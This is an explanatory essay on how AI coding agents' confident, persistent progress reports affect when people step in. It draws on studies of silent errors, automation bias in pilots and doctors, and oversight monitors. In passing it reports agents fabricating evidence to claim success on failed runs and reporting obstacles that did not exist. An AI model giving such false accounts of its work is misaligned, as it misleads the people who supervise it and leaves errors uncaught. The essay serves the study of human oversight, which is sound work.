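# How an AI assistant's confidence and persistence affect whether people step in, and when

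## Stepping in: what it is, when it pays and when it is late

An AI agent is an AI assistant that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, with little or no human input between steps. Programming is the most common use so far. Software engineering made up nearly half of about a million tool calls sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Agents make mistakes, and the people who give them tasks are usually responsible for the result. The main safeguard is that a person can step in, but this works only if people do so before a mistake does much damage.

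Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied people who supervise automatic systems. An agent built on a language model differs from those older systems in ways that may matter to its supervisor. It describes its work as it goes, in fluent, often confident prose, and it continues until it finishes or somebody stops it. It is still unclear whether these traits lead people to step in less often, and later, than the agent's errors warrant.

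### An hour with a coding agent

Suppose a developer who maintains a gym chain's software asks a coding agent to build a billing module. The agent has to total each member's charges, then create and email monthly invoices. The job takes an hour, in thirty steps of about two minutes, and the agent shows a short progress message on the screen after each step. The developer starts the run and goes to a meeting. At step 7 the agent writes the function that totals the charges, but the function ignores refunds. The test data contain no refunds, so every test passes, and the agent reports that the charge totals are complete. Over the remaining steps it builds invoices, a revenue report and a mailing routine using the wrong totals.

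The story is invented, but its parts are real. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the same refund defect in one of the tasks they gave to 36 people who could program in Python. They had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to check the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. The hour in the story is long for early 2026, when Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, its own coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand stretches had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. By August the company was recommending its newer models for runs of several hours.

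An *intervention* is any act by which a person stops, corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for acts that temporarily change an automatic process and then let it resume. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver can halt the car until children have passed, take the wheel to avoid tree roots, or change the distance at which the car turns. People can intervene in a coding agent's work in the same range of ways, from pressing the stop key to rewriting an instruction. The broader definition also includes ending the run permanently.

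A *timely intervention* is one made while the error can still be undone with little work. At step 8 the developer could repair the totals by changing a line or two. At step 30 she has invoices and a report to redo, and once the emails have gone out she can't take them back. Few actions are irreversible like this. Anthropic used Claude to classify the tool calls in its sample, and 0.8% were apparently irreversible. Stepping in late therefore mostly means more repair work, though occasionally the error can no longer be undone.

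*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling, since a person can distrust a system and still rely on it for lack of time. The definition does not assign blame. Someone who skips a check with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an error, and so accepts a wrong output, has overrelied, even though skipping the check was sensible. Showing that people intervene too little therefore requires showing that checking would have been worth the time and effort, as well as counting the errors they let through.

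The refund mistake is a *silent error*, one that causes no failed test, alert or visible breakdown. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six, though both of its datasets concentrate on security problems and the rate may not apply to ordinary work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a single personal-assistant agent in daily use, which had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. People found roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, after 13 hours to 60 days. This agent may not be typical, but its record shows why people can't rely on tests alone to catch errors.

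An *approval prompt* is a request for a person to allow a particular action before the agent takes it. For a long time, Claude Code issued one for nearly every action by default. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate is partly appropriate, since most of the actions were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that they did read some things. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have started without routine prompts, and an automatic classifier blocks actions it rates as dangerous.

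### Four steps between an error and its correction

*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a graphical display of what a coding agent changes, divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It is easier to find where oversight fails with a finer division, in which a person must look at the work, recognise the error, decide to act, and act in time. The developer in her meeting does not look. If she had opened her laptop at step 9, she might have read the new function without noticing what was missing. If she had noticed, she might have assumed that refunds would come later in the plan. If she had decided to deal with it after the meeting, the invoices might have gone out first. In research on automation, her lapse would be classed as an omission error, a failure to act because nothing prompted her, rather than a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation.

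Dissanayake and colleagues traced much of this path in a study where each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that the compulsory tests exposed, and in two it contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. For the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result, the researchers recorded how far along the path the participant got.

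| Point reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71. Almost all participants checked the agent's work, and the most common reason they missed a defect was that they checked the wrong thing. In 23 cases they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to check. A useful test in the billing task would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance was zero. In five cases the result that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the participant overlooked it. Once people recognised a defect, they nearly always fixed it.

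These figures depend a good deal on which defects the experimenters chose, since participants caught 75% of the errors in the billing task and 8% in another. Participants sat in a laboratory with the finished code in front of them and had to run the tests, so they were more likely to look for errors than they might otherwise have been. They could also repair a defect at any moment before handing the work over, so the experiment did not test whether people step in too late. It measures recognition well, but it cannot show how often or how late an absent user would have looked.

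A person who notices an agent's mistake still has to judge whether to step in, because agents correct some mistakes themselves. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people supervised agents on everyday tasks such as travel booking and on a cooking video game. In three trials of the game, participants saw that something had gone wrong but passed over the original error because they expected the agent to fix the problem later. That expectation had some basis, since *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of 610 successful runs.

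Counting interventions doesn't show how well people oversee an agent. Users of coding agents often step in. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, shows them interrupting the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objecting to its response after roughly 46% of prompts. Anthropic sorted half a million interruptions by their apparent reason. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user had what they needed and wanted to continue alone. Neither source counts the errors that drew no response, so a rate of 5% could be too low, too high or about right. A person's presence in the workflow is also weak evidence of good oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that this person may see too little, arrive too late, lack the resources to check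 or have no authority to stop the work.

### When a check pays

Looking takes time, so a sensible person will not look at everything. An illustrative model gives a simple rule for when looking is worth the time. Its numbers are round and don't describe any particular agent.

Let *c* be the cost of a check and *L* the extra cost of missing an error now and dealing with it later. Let *p* be the chance, as the person sees it, that the step just finished contains an error. Assume that a check always finds the error. Checking then costs *c* in every case, while not checking costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Checking pays when *pL* exceeds *c*, that is, when

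*p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose the developer needs 2 minutes to check the billing code and loses 40 minutes if she misses an error. The threshold is 2/40, or 5%. If she knows from experience that one step in ten goes wrong, *p* is 10%, which is above the threshold, so she should check.

Now the progress message arrives, and its wording is confident. How far should that lower *p*? It depends on how often such wording accompanies sound steps and how often it accompanies faulty ones. Suppose the figures are 95% and 80%. Out of 1,000 steps, 900 are sound and 855 of those come with a confident message; 100 are faulty and 80 of those come with one too. Among the 935 confident messages, then, 80 belong to faulty steps:

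*p* = 80/935 ≈ 8.6%.

The confident wording is evidence, but weak evidence. Checking still pays.

A developer who believes that confident wording accompanies only 20% of faulty steps does the same calculation with 20 in place of 80. She gets 20/875, or 2.3%, which is below the threshold, so she stays in her meeting. Given her belief, the decision is correct, because not checking saves her 2 minutes and has an expected loss of 0.9. But her belief is false, and the true expected loss is 3.4 minutes. She would be right to stay in the meeting if confident wording accompanied fewer than 45% of faulty steps.

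In the same example, a hesitant message comes with 45 of the sound steps and 20 of the faulty ones, so it raises the chance of error to 20 in 65, about 31%. Even when an agent's confidence is weak evidence that a step is sound, its rare expressions of doubt can still be useful warnings.

The least realistic assumption is that a check always finds the error. If it finds the error only with probability *d*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*dL*). In the experiment described above, participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. With *d* at 39%, the threshold rises from 5% to nearly 13%, above the developer's starting estimate of 10%, so skipping the check becomes the right choice. Because poor checks make it rational to check less, urging people to be more vigilant would do little good unless somebody also made the checks better or easier.

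People do seem to weigh things up in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they compare the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, and points out that hardly anyone picks an automatic reply for an important email to the boss. In experiments that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reviews, participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also reported checking less under time pressure and when little was at stake. So *c* and *L* affect behaviour in the expected direction. The dispute is about *p*, and about whether an agent's manner makes people's estimate of it less accurate.

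These quantities change during a run. The value of a check depends on how much later work it protects, as Zhou and colleagues showed in an experiment with 48 participants. Each participant supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played the cooking game, and most of the runs contained a planted error. In one condition participants confirmed the work only at the end, and in the other they also confirmed it at intermediate points, which a mathematical model chose to minimise the expected total time. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The tasks lasted about four minutes and the participants were paying attention throughout, so the percentages will not transfer to an hour's run with nobody watching. Earlier checks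 should still save more time than later ones, so a two-minute check should be worth more at step 8 of the billing job than at step 28.

The chance of error also changes during a session. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location and later reported that a configuration setting was missing, although it had already inspected the file that contained it. They tested whether such incidents cluster, using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. On recorded coding sessions, it predicted new incidents better than a model that didn't use the history of incidents. The analysis was exploratory and rested on 52 incidents in the held-out sessions. If the result holds, a developer who discovers one mistake should raise her estimate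 of the chance of error in the steps that follow. But their calculation of the best moment for a takeover assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident as it happens. When errors are silent, that assumption fails, and a lack of known incidents is poor evidence that the session is going well.

### How a small loss of attention becomes a long delay

Suppose the developer doesn't catch the error at step 7 immediately, and has the same chance of catching it at each later step. If that chance is 0.2, she will take 5 steps on average, because the mean wait for an event with constant probability *q* per step is 1/*q*. If her attention slips, perhaps by what feels to her like only a little, and the chance falls to 0.05, the mean wait is 20 steps. At two minutes a step, the average delay grows from 10 minutes to 40, and by then a thirty-step run is nearly over.

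Whether that delay matters depends on how soon the damage becomes irreversible. The best evidence for coding agents comes from Zhao and colleagues, who annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven language models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They marked three moments in each run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, passed the point of no recovery by about step 12, and shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. A typical failed run lasted 27 steps.

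In one of their cases, the agent ran a command at step 2 to move into the project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent continued as though it had worked. By step 6 it had committed itself to building a website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program could not save the work because it was not in a project folder. A supervisor who waited for an error message would have stepped in at least 21 steps after the original failure.

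The medians of 7 and 12 are five steps apart. Over five steps, a person with a 0.2 chance per step of catching the error catches it 67% of the time, and a person with a 0.05 chance catches it 23% of the time. These figures may be too high, since the median gap within a single run was only one step, although 44% of the decisive errors left three steps or more. However, "no recovery" in this study means that the agent did not recover on its own. A person who steps in at step 15 can still tell it to start again in the right folder, losing some minutes but not the project. The models also date from 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them), and newer ones fail on other tasks and perhaps at other points.

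A second study found a similar pattern in different systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In the larger of their two collections, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after a further 67%. Scaled to the developer's hour, that would be a mistake in minute 11 and a visible problem about forty minutes later. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure appeared, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, with no human check beyond a comparison with existing labels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the evidence a human supervisor would need to recognise the error is often in the trace (the record of steps and stated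 reasons that the user can read) well before anything breaks.

### The argument

The suspicion that an agent's manner keeps people from stepping in can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People read confidence and fluency as evidence that the work is correct.
2. Current agents show both on their failures nearly as often as on their successes.
3. When people believe the risk of error is lower, they check less and act less.
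4. Over long sessions repetition and the agent's persistence weaken checking further, while uncaught errors grow costlier.

Therefore people intervene less often and later than the errors warrant.

Confidence here means how sure an assistant claims or appears to be, in words, numbers or tone. Fluency means how easy to read, complete and well-formed the output is, regardless of what it claims. Persistence means that an agent keeps acting, or keeps defending its position, unless a person makes it stop. Under the decision rule, an intervention is warranted when looking and acting would be worthwhile given the true chance of error, regardless of what the user thinks that chance is.

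The argument needs both of the first two premises. If people ignored an agent's tone, misleading confidence would do no harm. If confidence did separate good steps from bad ones, people would be right to heed it; in the billing example, that would be true once confident wording accompanied fewer than 45% of the faulty steps. Discrimination, how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures, matters more here than calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Ibrahim and colleagues assert both that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability and that current models default to a confident style whether or not they are right, but theirs is a position paper, and these claims need experimental support. Zhao and colleagues offer suggestive support for the second premise: in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence.

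The premise about believed risk follows from the decision rule, but people do not always follow that rule. Participants in the Python experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the silent defect, which fits the premise. But they were almost as confident where they had caught it, and they had spent nearly twice as long on those tasks, so high confidence did not rule out thorough checking. They gave the ratings only after finishing, so the ratings do not show what they believed when they decided how hard to look. Only an experiment that changes the belief beforehand can test the premise properly.

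People may step in less as a session goes on, but more as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for the automatic system that replaces such prompts, and the testers were not working on their own code, but the drop is steep. In Anthropic's usage data, new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also approve actions automatically far more often, so they may have shifted from checking each action to watching the run as a whole. This could be an improvement. Anthropic sees it as one, and holds that good oversight means being in a position to intervene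 when it matters.

Stepping in more often than the errors warrant is also a failure. Thirty checks of two minutes each would fill the hour that the agent was supposed to free. Herrmann warns against making users permanently suspicious, because this takes effort and makes the whole arrangement perform worse, and adds that a system needing constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system that adjusts how much freedom an agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that slip through review, yet 11 wanted to hear from the agent only at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened.

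An unnecessary interruption can also spoil work that was going well. The clearest figures are for automatic monitors, not people. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) compared several monitors on 50 software tasks. Its own monitor intervened 242 times, helping in 109 cases and doing harm in 27, and raised the number of tasks solved from 15 to 22. Another monitor intervened 284 times and helped in only three cases. It rescued one run that would have failed and ruined six that would have succeeded.

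## Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators distinguish two ways a machine's help can weaken a person's checking. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It occurs in a particular decision, as when a pharmacist hands over the dose on the computer's label without reading the prescription. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The same pharmacist would show complacency in the routine between decisions by cutting tests of the dispensing machine from weekly to twice a year, although the machine is no more accurate than before.

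Skipping a check can be sensible, so a missed error does not prove automation bias or complacency. Distinguishing complacency from justified reliance requires comparing how often a person checks with how often checking would have been worthwhile.

Automation bias leads to both commission and omission errors. A pilot makes a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire, and an omission error by overlooking a gauge in the red because the computer raised no alarm.

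### Students and pilots in the simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students worked one at a time on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response.

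Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
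|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

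The students with the aid nevertheless scored five points higher overall. They gained about eleven points on the routine events and lost about six on the twelve events where the aid failed. But the aid alone would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to it. Exaggerated trust does not explain this, because the students underestimated the aid. They thought its instructions were right 82% of the time on average, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it to do their checking. Those who agreed that it allowed them to off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

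Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one such event, in which the cockpit's alert system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had heard during their preparation that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

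Complacency is harder to observe because it consists of not looking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, inferred it from the failures people missed. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

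When people had other work to do, those whose automation had constant reliability detected its failures substantially less often after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see.

### An explanation from attention

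Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them. A manual task suffers at once when its operator looks away, but an automated task usually continues to run well, so attention drifts towards the manual work and the arrangement seems to be working. When the automation then fails silently, the person isn't looking. When it gives a wrong instruction, the person hasn't been following the other evidence and would have to stop and gather it, which takes more effort than complying.

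If that is right, people should do much better when the contrary evidence is in front of them. Skitka tested this with a written scenario in which 70 students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference.

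The result suggests that students in the simulator probably did not read the correct gauge, rather than reading it and dismissing it. But the scenario gave participants the evidence without their having to look for it, so it cannot show how people handle a conflict they notice in the middle of other work. Some people also look at the evidence without taking it in, as a few participants in the Python experiment did.

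In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Telling students that they must verify every directive made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who were taught beforehand about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among students with ordinary training. But they missed as many unprompted events as everyone else.

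This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They find this bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Perhaps the lesson worked only for commission errors because an instruction appearing on the screen gives people a cue to check, and they have no such cue when the aid is silent.

People usually delegate a job to an AI agent so that they can do something else, and Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when people had something else to do. The students' aid gave plain instructions in a box on a screen, without any confident prose. Some loss of checking is therefore likely with any agent that usually works, whatever its style. The claim that an agent's manner matters needs evidence that confidence and fluency reduce checking further.

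### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine provides the closest evidence from professionals who use modern AI. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each one to a standard category of suspicion. The mammograms came with suggested categories that the radiologists believed were from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, and even very experienced ones were correct only 45.5% of the time.

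A much smaller study also found that training matters. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to diagnose children from real case histories, sometimes with help from software that underlines relevant behaviours and suggests whether the child is autistic. When the software was wrong, trainees never reached the correct diagnosis, while clinicians who had completed their training did so two-thirds of the time. These proportions are based on only about ten decisions. Clinicians were also highly confident whether the software was right or wrong, so a colleague could not have used their confidence to tell which diagnoses to question.

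*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that, unlike the previous two studies, used a chatbot. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group was offered unaltered recommendations. For the other, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

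Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound recommendations scored 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case.

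Every physician in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better or worse without it. It does show that wrong advice can do harm even when doctors have taken a course on evaluating AI and are free to ignore the advice. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial does not measure how often physicians would meet such errors in practice.

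A follow-up trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is designed to test a possible remedy. Some physicians will see how accurate ChatGPT-5.1 is in general and a colour that signals how confident it is about the case at hand. The researchers will check whether these physicians accept fewer of its wrong recommendations. The registry entry lists the trial as not yet enrolling, so it has no results.

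The harm from wrong advice must be weighed against the benefit of right advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and found that the evidence of harm came from single studies or studies with limited designs. The evidence of benefit in detection tasks is stronger. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two radiologists reading each image, and had 44% less reading to do. A radiologist can therefore follow some wrong suggestions and still find more cancers with the AI than without it, much as Skitka's students scored higher with a fallible aid.

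### Why people also ignore machines that are right

People also rely on automation too little. Clinicians dismiss most drug-safety warnings from prescribing software, and some of those warnings are correct. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation *disuse* and excessive reliance *misuse*. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often choose how sensitive an alarm system should be without considering how rare the danger is. When the danger is rare, most of the system's alarms will be false even if it is accurate.

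One workplace can produce both failures. Suppose that one prescription in 100 is dangerous, and that the software warns about 90% of the dangerous prescriptions and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 prescriptions, it will flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 warnings, or about 8%, are correct. A doctor who dismisses every warning will nearly always be right, and after a few weeks she may stop reading them.

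The same doctor also learns from the 892 prescriptions that the software passes without a warning. Only one of these is dangerous, so she has good reason to think that no warning means no danger, and she may stop looking up drug interactions herself. She will then dismiss a true warning when it comes among the false ones, which is disuse. She will also miss the one dangerous prescription that the software overlooked, which is an omission error. Both habits come from her experience with the same software, so she need not be too trusting or too suspicious by temperament.

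Changing the alarm's sensitivity reduces one problem and increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting warns about 70% of the dangerous prescriptions and 1% of the safe ones. The doctor now sees about 17 warnings, of which 7 are true, so they are worth reading. But three dangerous prescriptions now get no warning, up from one. A coding agent that asks permission for many harmless actions is like the more sensitive alarm, since its user can safely approve nearly every request.

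Disuse extends beyond alarms. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which some physicians could use GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. As Sánchez reports, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done far better by adopting its answers, at least on these written cases. Unlike the physicians in Qazi's trial, who followed a chatbot too readily when it was wrong, these physicians seem to have underused one that was usually right.

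### Is it a bias to follow an aid that is usually right?

The main objection to this research is that it treats sensible behaviour as a defect. Following an aid that is nearly always right can be the best policy even though it sometimes leads to errors. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes the human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Nobody who divides attention among several instruments can catch every signal, so a missed one does not show that the operator looked too rarely unless we know how often the operator should have looked.

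Studies that only count how many people follow wrong advice do not answer this objection. In Qazi's trial, half of the cases contained a serious error, but the physicians had no way of knowing that. If they expected ChatGPT to be right nine times in ten, accepting its advice on a case they found difficult may have been reasonable, even though the experimenters had deliberately made that advice wrong. Similarly, the sharp drop in the radiologists' accuracy shows that the suggestions influenced them, but an ideal reader would also have given weight to suggestions from a usually accurate system.

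Skitka's comparison is better because both groups faced the same events. Students without the aid caught 97% of the events that the aid missed, so people could catch them while also steering. The results give little support to the idea that students with the aid saved their attention for something more valuable. They did not follow the moving target significantly better than the others, find the task easier or report less effort. With 80 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in steering.

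The decision rule from the previous section, which compares the chance of an error with *c*/*L*, makes the comparison more exact. The students believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong. By that estimate, skipping a check made sense only if the burden of glancing at another part of the screen was more than 18% of the loss from an error. Using the true error rate lowers that threshold to 6%. A glance takes little effort, which suggests the students should have checked. But they took part for course credit, so an error also did them little harm, and nobody measured either quantity.

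The pilots are harder to defend. They had been told about the five other indicators, checking them would have taken little time given the consequences of losing an engine, and by their own account the computer's message was not sufficient grounds for a shutdown. They fell short of their own standard, so we can say they checked too little without calculating an optimal rate of checking. Nobody could die in the simulator, but the pilots were doing what they had trained for years to do, and the questionnaire suggests they knew what a careful pilot would have done.

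Another answer is to calculate how well a person and an aid could do together. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley had people decide whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave its judgement and an estimate of its certainty. He compared their performance with statistical models of how the two judgements might be combined. Such a benchmark can reveal underuse as well as overuse, and McCarley notes that people tend to underuse imperfect aids. Performance in both trials with a fallible aid looks poor against even a rough benchmark. Skitka's students did hardly better than the aid would have done alone, although they could see everything it got wrong. Goh's physicians with GPT-4 did hardly better than those without it, and much worse than GPT-4 alone.

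No experiment here does everything needed for a full answer. An experiment would have to fix the true error rate, let people learn it, measure the time and effort each check takes, attach a real loss to each missed error, and then compare how often people check with how often checking is worthwhile. For AI agents, the time and effort of checking matter most. Glancing at a gauge takes a second, while reading an unfamiliar function takes minutes and may reveal nothing. A developer who skips as many checks as Skitka's students did might be making a reasonable choice if her checks take that much more work and her agent's errors are easy to fix.

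## What expressed confidence does to the people who rely on it

The aid that the students in Skitka's study followed gave instructions without indicating how confident it was. Later experiments with language models and simulated advisers tested whether confidence itself changes what people do, by varying how confident the assistant seemed while keeping its answers the same. They found that people follow confident wording closely when they have little else to judge by, and much less closely when they can examine the evidence themselves.

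### Numbers, phrases and plain statements

An assistant can express confidence as a number, such as "80%", or a label, such as "high", but in conversation it more often uses a phrase. Linguists call phrases like "I'm certain" *strengtheners*, and phrases like "I'm not sure, but" *weakeners* or hedges. An assistant can also give its answer without saying how certain it is.

Phrases are vaguer than numbers, though people do attach rough numbers to them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier psychological studies to give each of 115 phrases an average value between 0 and 1. "Toss-up" averaged 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. Language models use some of these phrases differently. They often write "possible" when their confidence is much higher than a human reader would infer from the word.

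People tend to take an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. They judged human advisers this way long before they had AI ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) draw on research into this habit, including work by Price and Stone (2004) and by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), and note that it is strongest when people have no clear information about the adviser's accuracy.

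Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge often works among people. A colleague who is certain which platform the train leaves from has probably looked it up, and one who is guessing will usually admit it, partly because colleagues remember who was confidently wrong. Someone who does the same with an AI assistant assumes that its confidence reflects its knowledge in the same way. In the billing example, the developer makes this assumption in believing that only 20% of faulty steps are worded confidently.

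### When people have only the wording

The simplest experiment tested the effect of wording alone. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 people hard questions about capital cities and showed them only the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on 89% of the answers whose opening words expressed certainty and 9.5% of those whose opening words expressed uncertainty.

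Participants relied on answers that began "I'm 100% certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 16% for "Maybe it's". Most importantly, they relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" 86% of the time, almost as often as on stated certainty.

An assistant can therefore seem sure without saying that it is. When the researchers put ordinary questions to models from 2023, only about 5% of the answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt, partly because the human raters whose preferences shape a model's training tend to mark hedged answers down. A progress message such as "Charge totals complete" has no such marker either. If users take messages like this as near-certain, removing phrases like "I'm confident" from an agent's messages will barely change users' confidence, and only adding hedges would lower it.

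The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of hedges. Participants who chose to look an answer up only had to click a button, not do the search. Someone who has to spend ten minutes checking may be more willing to accept an answer hedged with "I think it's".

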